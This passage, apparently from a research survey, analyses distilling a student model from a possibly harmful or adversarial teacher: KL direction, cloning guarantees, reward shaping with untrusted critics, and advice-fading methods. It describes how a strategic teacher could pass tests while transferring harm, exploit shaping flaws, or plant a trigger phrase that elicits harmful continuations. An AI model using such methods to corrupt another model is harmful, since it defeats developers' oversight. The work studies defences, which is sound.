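where the KL is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's continuations once v is in place. The student is therefore drawn to tokens after which it already agrees with the teacher. Suppose a teacher starts a refusal 17.5% of the time, and the KL is 0.5 after a refusal and 5 after a real answer. The distorted teacher then refuses about 95% of the time. In the experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, and a smaller student trained with the full update refused nearly all of them. Students trained token by token did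 not have this problem.

### Guarantees that depend on the teacher

Teacher-driven distillation is ordinary supervised learning, so with enough data the student matches the teacher in the states the teacher visits. Convergence is harder to establish for on-policy distillation. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that its update is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual convergence argument doesn't apply. If a developer adds environment reward, training can cycle forever.

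Pure cloning does converge, at least for a tabular student, meaning one that stores separate probabilities for every state. The student must also keep every action possible. Write d(s) for how often the teacher visits state s and d_θ(s) for how often the student does. The inner product of the on-policy update and the teacher-driven one is

Σₛ d(s) d_θ(s) ‖∇ℓ(s)‖²

No term in this sum is negative, so on-policy training also keeps reducing the teacher-driven loss until the student matches the teacher in every state the teacher reaches.

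The proof holds for any teacher. In the corridor, a teacher that always steps left passes through the start and the four cells to its left. A student that matches the teacher in those five cells always ends at −1.

On-policy training can make the copy worse in places where the teacher never goes. Suppose two students start by tossing a coin in every cell to choose a direction, train on this teacher, and then begin a new run one step from the right end. The teacher-driven student had no training in the four cells on that side, so it still tosses a coin there and reaches the right end 80% of the time. The on-policy student wandered into those cells early in training and received the teacher's advice for them. If it has learned that advice fully, it walks all the way to the wrong end.

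General theorems about imitation also compare the student with its teacher. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that

|V_student − V_teacher| ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

where V is the expected return, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor. D is the average total variation distance between the two policies in the states the teacher visits. With only two actions, this distance is the difference between the probabilities that the policies give to either one.

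This is reassuring if the teacher is good, but the same theorem can guarantee that the student fails if the teacher is harmful. With γ = 0.9, the adversarial teacher in the corridor has a discounted return of about −0.66. A student that steps right once in 1,000 steps has D = 0.001, so its return is within 0.2 of the teacher's, which makes it at most about −0.46.

More data makes this outcome more certain. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a student that chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the teacher's. After n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole runs is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The corridor's nine inner cells allow 512 deterministic policies. With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.018, and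 doubling the data halves it. The bound is the same whether the teacher steps left or right.

A developer would often prefer a guarantee that compares the student with an error-free version of the teacher. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a recent result showing that, when the teacher is noisy, the number of recorded examples needed to match the error-free version can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step has a one in ten chance of being wrong, only about one demonstration in 38,000 completes 100 steps without an error. An on-policy algorithm avoids the exponential growth when the developer knows how the noise corrupts the teacher, but the developer has to learn this from something other than the teacher's behaviour.

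### Which way round to take the loss

Suppose a teacher in some state takes a harmful action 60% of the time and a good one 40% of the time. A student that minimises the cross-entropy H(p, q) also takes the harmful action 60% of the time. A student that minimises the reversed cross-entropy, H(q, p), takes it every time, because its loss is then 0.511, compared with 0.673 for an exact copy of the teacher. A student that minimises either KL divergence matches the teacher's 60%, as long as it can represent the teacher's policy.

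If the teacher steps left with probability 0.6 in every cell of the corridor, an exact copy reaches the right end in 12% of runs and has an average undiscounted return of −0.77. A student that minimises the reverse cross-entropy in each cell always steps left, so it never reaches the right end and its return is −1. If the teacher instead steps right with probability 0.6, the exact copy's average return is +0.77 and the other student's is +1.

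The reversed cross-entropy therefore removes harmful behaviour that the teacher shows only occasionally, but the student always takes a harmful action if it is the teacher's most frequent choice. This can happen even when the teacher acts well most of the time. If a teacher takes a harmful action 40% of the time and each of two good actions 30% of the time, the student takes the harmful action every time.

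The two KL divergences lead to the same result, but they can differ greatly in speed. For example, a student might start out taking the harmful action once in 1,000 times and learn from a teacher that takes it 60% of the time. Under forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to that action's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.599. Under reverse KL, the slope is 0.0073, about 80 times smaller, because it is multiplied by the student's small probability of taking the action. Strauss and colleagues prove that reverse KL can produce almost no learning signal even when the student and teacher behave very differently.

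Another test used a coding task that required programming interfaces published after the student's release. Students trained with forward KL learned to use them, while those trained with reverse KL struggled. Reverse KL should also delay the transfer of a harmful habit that the student lacks, but it doesn't prevent it. It doesn't delay the transfer of habits that the student already has in a mild form.

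The direction has a lasting effect when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student fully trained with forward KL is more random than its teacher by a precise amount:

average entropy of student = average entropy of teacher + remaining KL divergence

This holds for models with the usual softmax output layer, including language models. A student that doesn't fully match its teacher under forward KL therefore spreads its probability more widely than the teacher does. Reverse KL usually makes the student less random than the teacher, but in the paper's small model it makes the student more random when the task is very hard.

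A student may also be unable to copy a teacher because it lacks some of the teacher's inputs. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this as an irreducible gap in robotics, where teachers often train on exact measurements and students on less direct observations. Suppose a teacher takes a harmful action with probability 0.999 when a hidden signal is present and 0.001 otherwise. A student without access to the signal has to take the harmful action with the same probability in both cases.

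If the signal is present 1% of the time, a student trained with forward KL takes the harmful action about 1.1% of the time. This matches the teacher's overall rate, but the student takes it in situations where the teacher would almost always have behaved well. Reverse KL strengthens whichever behaviour is more common, so the student's rate is only 0.11% in this case. If the signal is present 60% of the time, the rate is 60% with forward KL and 80% with reverse KL.

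A language model can infer from the text so far which of several teachers to imitate. Di and colleagues show that a student trained with forward KL on several teachers weights them, at each token, by how likely each is to have written the text up to that point. Suppose 1% of the training texts come from a harmful teacher that opens half of its texts with a certain phrase, and the other teachers use the phrase once in 10,000 texts. After writing the phrase, the student continues like the harmful teacher 98% of the time. A user could cause the same behavior by putting the phrase in the student's context. The other 99% of the training data gives almost no protection there, because it hardly contains the phrase.

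### The corridor experiment

Czarnecki and colleagues used the corridor to compare cloning with methods that take value estimates from the teacher. They report the eleven-cell version (T = 5) in the main paper and other lengths in the appendix. The good teacher always steps right and the other always steps left. They constructed the second teacher's critic from the good teacher's critic, and describe it as adversarial.

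With the good teacher, the cloning methods reached the best possible score very quickly. Shaping, which gives the student extra reward for moves that raise the teacher's value estimate, was much slower but still did better than training with no teacher.

With the adversarial teacher, every cloning method failed. The student that used the critic for shaping still learned the task, because it also received the true reward, and extra reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best. But a bad critic can make learning much slower.

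Another method, bootstrapping, uses the teacher's critic instead of the student's own estimate to predict what will happen after the next step. In the experiment, the student trained this way did better than the adversarial teacher but did not solve the task. Bootstrapping only guarantees a result at least as good as the teacher's, and here the teacher's result is the worst possible.

The methods that learned fastest from the good teacher were the ones that failed with the bad one. Both results occur because a cloning student relies on the teacher's actions to lead it to the reward. A shaping student has to find the reward itself, which takes longer but lets it recover from bad advice.

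The speed tests on 1,000 random grid worlds measured how quickly a student comes to perform like its teacher, so they are a reason to choose on-policy distillation only if the teacher is worth copying. Each world was a 20 × 20 grid with walls and scattered rewards between −10 and +10, and the agent started in the centre. The teacher had learned each world by trial and error and was competent. On-policy students learned three times as fast as teacher-driven students and needed only about a tenth as many steps as students that trained on all states equally.

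In the grid worlds, copying a mistaken teacher can also go wrong late in training. When the teacher took the wrong action in a quarter of states, the cloning students' reward rose as they came to roughly resemble the teacher, then gradually fell as they learned to copy its mistakes exactly. The corridor with a single flipped cell shows why. An exact copy of the teacher never gets past that cell, while a half-trained student that still steps right there one time in ten gets through after about ten attempts, even though its imitation loss is higher.

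### What small worlds leave out

All of these students were tabular. A tabular student can represent any teacher, and what it learns in one state doesn't affect other states. Neural networks share parameters between states, so harmful teaching in one situation can change behaviour in situations that the training never covered. Czarnecki and colleagues leave the role of such networks open. The convergence proof also relies on the student visiting every state many times, which is impossible when the states are all the texts that a language model could write.

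The corridor also makes it unusually easy to recover from a bad teacher. An untrained agent moving at random reaches the right end in half of its runs, so a student that uses the true reward soon finds that reward. In a task where random behaviour almost never succeeds, a student with a harmful critic might not find the reward in any practical amount of time. The adversarial teacher is also easy to detect, because it does harm in every state and a single run exposes it. A strategic teacher would probably behave well in most states, and a student that copied it faithfully would then pass most tests.

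Experiments with larger networks support the main result for cloning. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2025) damaged trained teachers by adding random noise to their parameters, then trained students from these teachers in four Atari games and four Procgen games, whose levels are randomly generated. Scores are fractions of the undamaged teacher's score.

| Games | Damaged teacher | Teacher-driven student | On-policy student | Student also trained on game reward |
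|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Procgen | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The cloning students scored close to their damaged teachers, even though their larger networks could have represented a better policy. The Atari figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the on-policy student runs from 0.30 to 0.64, so its apparent advantage over the teacher may be due to chance.

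Language models can faithfully copy a teacher's bad preferences. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found this with a teacher that favoured overlong, repetitive answers. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) attributes the problem to the forward KL objective, which reinforces the teacher's actions whether or not they improve the student's result.

Spigler's teachers were mistaken, not adversarial. Random damage makes a network play badly, but it doesn't make the network pursue the lowest score.

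## Using the teacher's value estimates as hints

In the corridor experiment, shaping was the only way of using the adversarial teacher that let the student solve the task. With shaping, the student earns the true reward, and the teacher's critic adds a bonus or penalty after each step.

Shaping is dangerous if the teacher can set the bonuses freely. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The program learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

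The same problem occurs in a shorter corridor with five cells, numbered −2 to 2, where the student starts at 0. Reaching cell 2 earns +1, reaching cell −2 earns −1, and γ is 0.9. Walking right to cell 2 takes two steps and has a discounted return of 0.9. If a teacher adds a reward of 0.5 only for each step from 0 to 1, walking to cell 2 earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, but stepping back and forth between 0 and 1 forever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy under the new reward never finishes the task.

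### Why the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. It starts with a potential, Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. For a step from state s to state s′, the student receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The student receives an extra reward equal to the potential Φ of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. In distillation, the natural choice for Φ is the teacher's critic.

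Suppose the student passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The bonus for step k is discounted by γᵏ, so the total is

Σ γᵏ [γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in between cancel. The step into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the next step subtracts it. If the potential is zero in every state where a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true of a run that never ends if the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero.

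Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument also works from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in s equally. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) prove in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the result also holds when the best policy is stochastic.

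The proof does not depend on where Φ comes from. Even if a teacher with full knowledge of the student designed Φ to do as much harm as possible, the best policy would stay the same.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma describes several wider classes of safe bonus that rely on such knowledge.

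The condition on end states is easy to overlook, and a harmful teacher could exploit that mistake. Suppose the critic gives the left end of the five-cell corridor a value of 3 and the developer uses it. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and a student that walks left gains 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. Its return rises from −0.9 to 1.53, which is more than the 0.9 for walking right. The developer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at both ends, whatever the critic outputs there. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential won't satisfy this condition by itself. The developer also needs to set the potential to zero at the last state of any run that stops at a time limit.

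### The worst policy's critic

Suppose the teacher in the five-cell corridor always steps left, and its critic honestly estimates the true reward that this policy will earn. The values of cells −1, 0 and 1 are then −1, −0.9 and −0.81. The student's first step to the right earns a bonus of

0.9 × (−0.81) − (−0.9) = +0.171

while its first step to the left earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−0.9) = 0. The worst possible policy has a critic that points the student in the right direction, because the further a cell is from the bad end, the longer the teacher takes to reach it.

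The critic could instead estimate the teacher's own objective, which is the true reward with its sign reversed. The three values become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the first step right now costs 0.171. Over the whole run this makes no difference to which route is best:

| Route from cell 0 | True return | Shaped by the honest critic | Shaped by the negated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to the end | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
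| Back and forth between 0 and −1 forever | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Left to the end | −0.9 | 0 | −1.8 |

The honest critic adds 0.9 to every route and the negated critic subtracts 0.9, so going right beats going left by 1.8 in both cases. The middle row shows how the cancellation deals with loops. Under the honest critic, the student earns a bonus of 0.19 every time it steps back from −1 to 0. The discounted sum of those bonuses is 0.9, the same as for every other route, so, unlike in the bicycle problem, the bonuses don't favor looping.

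If a critic gives the true values of the worst possible policy, the shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is zero for a worst action and positive for any other, because that policy's value in a state is the lowest that any action can lead to. Czarnecki and colleagues state the opposite, that a student with the worst possible teacher is penalised for anything except the worst actions. They present this as the mirror image of a result they prove, that an optimal teacher's critic penalises every departure from the best path. Their claim about the worst teacher is right if the critic has the sign of the reward reversed.

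The paper gives little detail about how the critic for its experiment was made. It describes setting the bad teacher's value function equal to the good teacher's, "thus creating adversarial value function". Taken literally, this would give the student a helpful critic, and bootstrapping from it would have solved the task, but the paper reports that bootstrapping failed. The critic was probably negated or mirrored in some way, since either change produces the reported failure.

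This makes the experiment a poor guide to how much a bad critic slows learning, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that shaping is safe, because the theorem covers every critic. The size of the hints depends heavily on the discount. Czarnecki and colleagues generally used γ = 0.99. With that discount, a critic that accurately values the worst policy in the eleven-cell corridor gives a hint of only 0.019 for the first step to the right. Without discounting, the hint is zero because every cell has a value of −1.

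### A bad potential is a bad starting belief

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what a bad critic does to a student that is still learning. He considers Q-learning, in which the student keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took some of the way towards

r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

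Wiewiora compares two students, one that receives the shaping bonus and one that receives no bonus but starts with the first student's initial estimates plus Φ(s) in each state s. He proves by induction that if both have the same experiences, they make the same updates, so their estimates for every action in state s always differ by Φ(s). Any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates therefore makes the same choices for both students. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for occasional random moves, and the usual softmax rule.

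A harmful critic can therefore only give such a student false initial value estimates. The student has to correct these by exploring, and the time this takes depends on both the overall level of the estimates and their direction.

In the five-cell corridor, surprisingly, a student can learn to reach the right end with the negated critic but not with the honest one. This student replaces its old estimate completely at each update, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and steps left when there is a tie. With the negated critic, its first run ends at −2. In its second run it wanders for twelve steps before reaching the right end, and from the third run on it walks straight there. With the honest critic, it walks to the left end in every run and never collects the 0.171 for stepping right, because it never tries that step.

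The difference is that the negated critic starts the student with values that are mostly too high. When the student steps left, the result is worse than expected, so its estimate for left falls and stepping right looks better by comparison. The honest critic starts the student with values that match what going left earns, so going left never lowers the estimate. This student learns the task only after two lucky exploratory steps, one right from cell 0 and another right from cell 1. With no critic, the student ends up moving back and forth between 0 and −1.

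Wiewiora cites earlier work showing how large this effect can be. When a student's starting estimates are below the true values, the time it takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. So the most effective attack on a shaped student is probably to give low values everywhere. If the critic values all three inner cells at −1,000, the student receives a bonus of 1,000 wherever a run ends, and it will tend to settle for the first ending it finds.

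A developer has some simple defences, because any function of the state is a valid potential. The developer can clip the critic's values to the range of possible returns, here −1 to 1, and then add 2 to the value of every non-terminal cell. Those values are then all at least as high as the best possible return, so the student explores widely and no longer takes exponential time to learn, at least in a small deterministic task. The drawback is that the student also tries many actions that a good critic would have steered it away from. A language model also has so many states that even polynomial time would be too slow.

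Even a perfect critic may help very little if the student's initial value estimates are set at the wrong level. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this on a 25 × 25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential. This gives every optimal step a shaped value of zero and every other step a negative value. If the student's estimates all start at zero, it can't distinguish an optimal action from an untried one, so it has to try every action. If they start slightly below zero, the student immediately prefers the first optimal action it tries.

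*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, and notes that students that learn a model of their environment can provably benefit from certain kinds of shaping. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the result to neural networks without further argument. He reports that adding a constant to the potential changes how well deep networks learn, although in the theory it makes no difference.

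If the student learns from the whole remaining return instead of one-step estimates, a bad critic only makes its updates noisier. From state s onwards, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s) whatever the student does, and subtracting the same number from every action's return leaves the average update unchanged.

### Replacing future reward with the critic

Bootstrapping uses the same critic in a much riskier way. The student judges an action by

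r + γV(s′)

where V is the teacher's critic. Here the critic's number replaces everything that happens after the next step. In shaping, the student pays back each potential when it leaves the state, so it has to collect the real reward in the end. A bootstrapping student never pays anything back.

With the negated critic in the five-cell corridor, a student in cell 0 compares 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for stepping left with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for stepping right, so it goes left. In cell −1, stepping left again would earn the real reward of −1, while stepping right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it goes back. It shuttles between the two cells forever and earns 0, which is better than the teacher's −0.9. The student sees the true reward only when it is one step from an end, so it avoids the bad end but never gets close enough to the good end to see the reward there.

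With the honest critic, the same student solves the task. From cell 0, it values a step right at −0.729 and a step left at −0.9, so it steps right. From cell 1, it can observe the real reward.

The guarantee that a bootstrapping student does at least as well as its teacher assumes that the critic gives the teacher's true values. Czarnecki and colleagues prove it by working outwards from the start. In each state, the student could match the teacher by following it from there on, and it learns to take an action that looks at least as good. With the mistaken teacher in the grid worlds, bootstrapping did better than copying but levelled off early. A critic that gave every state a value of zero led to very poor results.

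This guarantee gives no protection against a teacher that gives deliberately false values. Suppose the critic gives cell −1 a value of 0 and cells 0 and 1 a value of −2. In cell 0, the student goes left, because left is estimated at 0 and right at −1.8. In cell −1, it continues to the left end, which is the wrong one, because the real reward there is −1 and turning back is estimated at −1.8. If the developer used these values for shaping instead, going right would still beat going left by 1.8.

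### Advice about actions

Many teachers can't provide a value for every state but can say which actions they like. Xiao and colleagues describe a version of shaping for this case, in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the student takes next. The bonuses still cancel except for −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the student has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it compares them.

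In cell 0 of the short corridor, for example, the true values are 0.9 for stepping right and 0.729 for stepping left, if the student acts well afterwards. Suppose the potential is 1 for stepping right in cell 0 and 0 everywhere else. The shaped values are then −0.1 and 0.729. A student that compares these directly goes left, although the teacher recommended going right. Adding the potential back restores 0.9 and 0.729.

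A method from 2015, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), seemed to remove the need for this correction. It accepts any advice in the form of a reward, R_expert(s, a), which the teacher pays for actions it likes. While the student learns the task, it also learns a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), using −R_expert as the reward, and it receives the changes in Φ as shaping. The minus sign makes the method work as intended. Once the student has learned Φ fully,

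Φ(s, a) = −R_expert(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

so the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R_expert(s, a), which is exactly what the teacher wanted to pay. The original paper argued that the student's estimates would be off only by the initial value of Φ, so that starting Φ at zero would leave the best policy unchanged.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), co-written by one of DPBA's inventors, showed that this is wrong. The cancellation starts from the student's current step, so the estimates are off by the current value of Φ(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions. Once the student has learned Φ, it is training on the true reward plus whatever reward the teacher gives, so the bicycle problem returns.

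One test used a 2 × 2 grid with a discount of 0.3, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the teacher adds a reward of 1 for moving away from it. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while repeatedly stepping away and returning forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, if the teacher rewards only the steps away. Students trained with DPBA did not converge to the best policy. Raising the initial rate of random moves from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help, as expected when the reward itself is wrong.

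Adding the current Φ back when choosing actions let the students learn the task despite the bad advice. But with good advice, students with this correction learned more slowly than students with no advice at all. Behboudian and colleagues explain that Φ keeps falling as the teacher gives rewards. The correction uses the latest and lowest value, but the student received its earlier bonuses when Φ was higher, so the net effect is to discourage the student from following the teacher's advice.

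### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The student learns Q from the true reward only, and learns Φ from the advice as before. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each run, so the student stops using the advice after C runs. It then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from what it learned in the advised runs. Misleading advice therefore can't change the final result, provided that the student still explores enough after the advice ends.

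On the 2 × 2 grid, students using PIES found the best policy when the teacher was bad and learned a little faster than unaided students when the teacher was good. Good advice gave a clearer advantage on a 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, a standard task in which the student balances a pole on a moving cart.

These results are less useful than they appear for a developer with an untrusted teacher. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and kept the best one for each teacher, which was 5 runs for the bad teacher and 50 for the good one. They also tuned the learning rates separately. A developer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune this way, and risks either fading out good advice too soon or letting a bad teacher direct the student for longer. The PIES tests with misleading advice also used only the four-cell grid, where an unaided student learns the task in very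 few runs.

PIES also gives the teacher some control over what the student does during training. That is harmless in a grid but could matter if the student acts in the real world. Potential-based shaping affects which actions the student tries too, but only through its estimates.

Another way to limit the effect of bad advice is to adjust the weights of the shaping rewards to improve the true return. Bahrpeyma describes work by Hu and colleagues, from 2020, that does this with an outer training process. Their results suggest that the method can exploit useful shaping, ignore harmful shaping and sometimes turn unhelpful signals into useful ones. It takes more computation, and choosing weights by performance doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

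To fade out a potential and keep the guarantee, a developer has to set the bonus to γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight before the step and w′ the weight after it. Multiplying the whole bonus by w breaks the cancellation, because the amount added when the student enters a state then differs, after discounting, from the amount subtracted when it leaves.

### Keeping the cancellation intact

The same problem occurs whenever the critic changes a state's value between the student's arrival and its departure. Suppose the teacher values cell −1 at 1 when the student arrives and at 0 when it leaves, and values every other cell at 0. The student gains 0.9 each time it enters the cell and loses nothing when it leaves. Moving back and forth between cells 0 and −1 then earns 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7, compared with 0.9 for reaching the goal. A strategic teacher could do this deliberately, and a language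 model that gives slightly different scores each time it is asked could do it by accident. The developer can prevent both by asking for each state's value once per visit and using that number for both the arrival and the departure.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko showing that the potential can change during training and the bonuses will still cancel, provided each bonus uses the potential in force on arrival and the potential in force on departure. He adds that the theorem does not automatically cover potentials that depend on the student's internal state, such as its current policy. A strategic teacher that watches the student would supply such a potential. The bonuses would still cancel within each run, but the teacher could keep changing the target of the student's estimates.

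Many students save their past steps and train on them again later, which creates another risk. If the developer updates a saved step's arrival value but keeps the old departure value, the cancellation fails. Recalculating both with the current critic is sound at that moment, but the student's reward then changes slightly with every critic update.

Bahrpeyma cites a 2026 preprint by Müller and Kudenko as an example in which this matters. Their method learns a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, which can judge images against a written goal. It periodically retrains the potential and recalculates the rewards of saved steps. Müller and Kudenko say that the best policy stays the same, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this because the published description doesn't make clear how the recalculation works.

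All of these guarantees also assume that the student receives the true reward. Potential-based shaping is safe because it adds no objective of its own, so without the true reward, every policy has the same shaped return from a given start, −Φ(s₀), and the student has no reason to prefer any of them. A developer can use shaping where answers can be checked, as with a program that has to pass tests. Bahrpeyma notes that there is no separate true reward when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. Shaping would then preserve the best policy under the learned reward, even if that reward is faulty.

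## Combining imitation with the student's own reward

A shaping student learns slowly because it never copies the teacher's actions, and copying a good teacher is the fastest way to learn. A developer with a true reward can have both. The student imitates the teacher and earns reward at the same time, and a weight b sets how much reward it gives up to stay close to the teacher:

expected reward − b × divergence from the teacher

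A large b makes the student copy the teacher, and b = 0 leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. For values in between, the outcome depends on how much reward the student can gain or lose and on the direction of the KL divergence.

### How much reward overrules the teacher

Take a single decision, in which the teacher picks action a with probability p(a), the student picks it with probability q(a), and it earns r(a). With reverse KL, which puts the student first, the student maximises

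Σ q(a) r(a) − b Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)]

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so r(a) − b log [q(a)/p(a)] has to be the same for every action. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through this step with a Lagrange multiplier, and the solution is

q*(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. It rewrites the whole objective as b log Z − b KL(q‖q*). The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the second is zero only when q equals q*.

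Suppose there are two actions, one good and one harmful. The good one earns 1 more unit of reward, and the teacher takes it 1% of the time. The teacher's odds of taking the good action are 1 to 99, and the reward multiplies those odds by e^(1/b). At b = 1 the factor is 2.7, and the student takes the good action about 3% of the time. At b = 0.2 the factor is 148, and the student takes it 60% of the time. At b = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the student takes it 99.5% of the time.

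The student prefers the good action when

gap / b > ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is now the teacher's probability for the good action and the gap is the difference in reward. For p = 1% the right-hand side is 4.6, so b has to be below 0.22. For a teacher that takes the good action once in a million times it is 13.8, and b has to be below 0.072. Making the good action 10,000 times rarer only forces the developer to cut b to a third.

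Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, treat the same effect as a fault because they want language models to keep several ways of solving a problem. They prove that once gap/b passes a finite threshold, the best policy puts almost all of its probability on one strategy. A developer with a harmful teacher wants this concentration, but the proof requires a reference policy that gives every strategy some probability.

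If the teacher never takes the good action, p is zero for that action and so is q*, whatever the reward, because giving it any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite. A strategic teacher can therefore stop the student from taking the good action by never taking it itself.

A simple precaution is to mix the teacher's distribution with a uniform one before measuring the divergence. If the mixture is 1% uniform over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least about 0.00000008. A gap/b of 16.4 is then enough for the reward to outweigh even a teacher that gives the right token zero probability.

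Robots and other systems with continuous actions have a related problem, because a very confident teacher gives almost no probability to actions far from its preferred one. Suppose the teacher's and student's actions follow bell curves whose centres are 0.5 apart, and the student's standard deviation is 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 if the teacher's standard deviation is also 0.1, and about 1,300 if it is 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) warns that such a confident teacher can make the penalty extremely large in states far from the demonstrations, and that setting a minimum standard deviation isn't enough on its own for effective learning.

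### Longer tasks

The formula also covers whole texts, if p is the probability of the text and the KL compares complete texts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the version for each token. The student multiplies the teacher's probability for the token by exp(V/b), where V is the value of the text up to and including that token:

V = b log E[exp(reward / b)]

E averages over the ways the teacher might finish the text. V is close to the teacher's average reward from that point when b is large, and close to the highest reward the teacher has any chance of reaching when b is small.

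The threshold rises with the number of decisions. Suppose a text earns a reward of 1 if all five of its tokens are right and 0 otherwise, and the teacher gets each token right 1% of the time. The teacher then writes the right text once in 10 billion attempts, so b has to be below 0.043. At b = 0.2, which gave the good action a 60% probability in a single decision, the student writes the right text about once in 67 million attempts.

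Language-model training often uses much smaller values of b. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets b to 0.001 in its experiments. The formula implies that a gap of 1 would then outweigh 217 such decisions in a row. But the formula describes a student that has finished training. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher still has to write the right text by chance before it can be rewarded for it.

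### The opposite direction

With forward KL, which puts the teacher first, the optimum has a different form. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives it as

q(a) = b p(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This applies when the teacher gives the best action some probability.

If the teacher never takes the good action, the student maximises gap × (1 − h) + b log h, where h is the student's probability of taking the harmful action. The best value is h = b/gap when b is smaller than the gap. Otherwise, the student always takes the harmful action.

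The table gives the share of good actions for a reward gap of 1.

| b | Reverse KL, teacher good 1% of the time | Forward KL, teacher good 1% of the time | Reverse KL, teacher never good | Forward KL, teacher never good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99% | 0% | 99% |

Under forward KL, the teacher can't rule out any action, but the student can't completely drop any action the teacher takes, because the penalty for that would also be infinite. The harmful share falls only in proportion to b, while under reverse KL it falls exponentially. If the remaining share is 1%, a student that makes 100 such decisions in a run will take at least one harmful action in 63% of runs.

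So reverse KL is safer when the teacher might add harmful actions but still leaves the good ones possible. Forward KL is safer when the teacher might withhold the good action and an occasional harmful one is tolerable. A developer worried about both problems can use reverse KL with the randomised teacher described above.

When the developer trusts the teacher but not the reward, excluding actions the teacher would never take protects against a bad reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds a weakness in this protection. In practice, the reference is a model trained to imitate the trusted person, and it gives some probability to actions that its training hasn't ruled out, even if the person would never take them. The paper proposes a more cautious imitator that implements the rule "Don't do anything I might never do". This rule may leave the student with no acceptable action,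 so the student must be able to decline to act.

### Where the reward is silent

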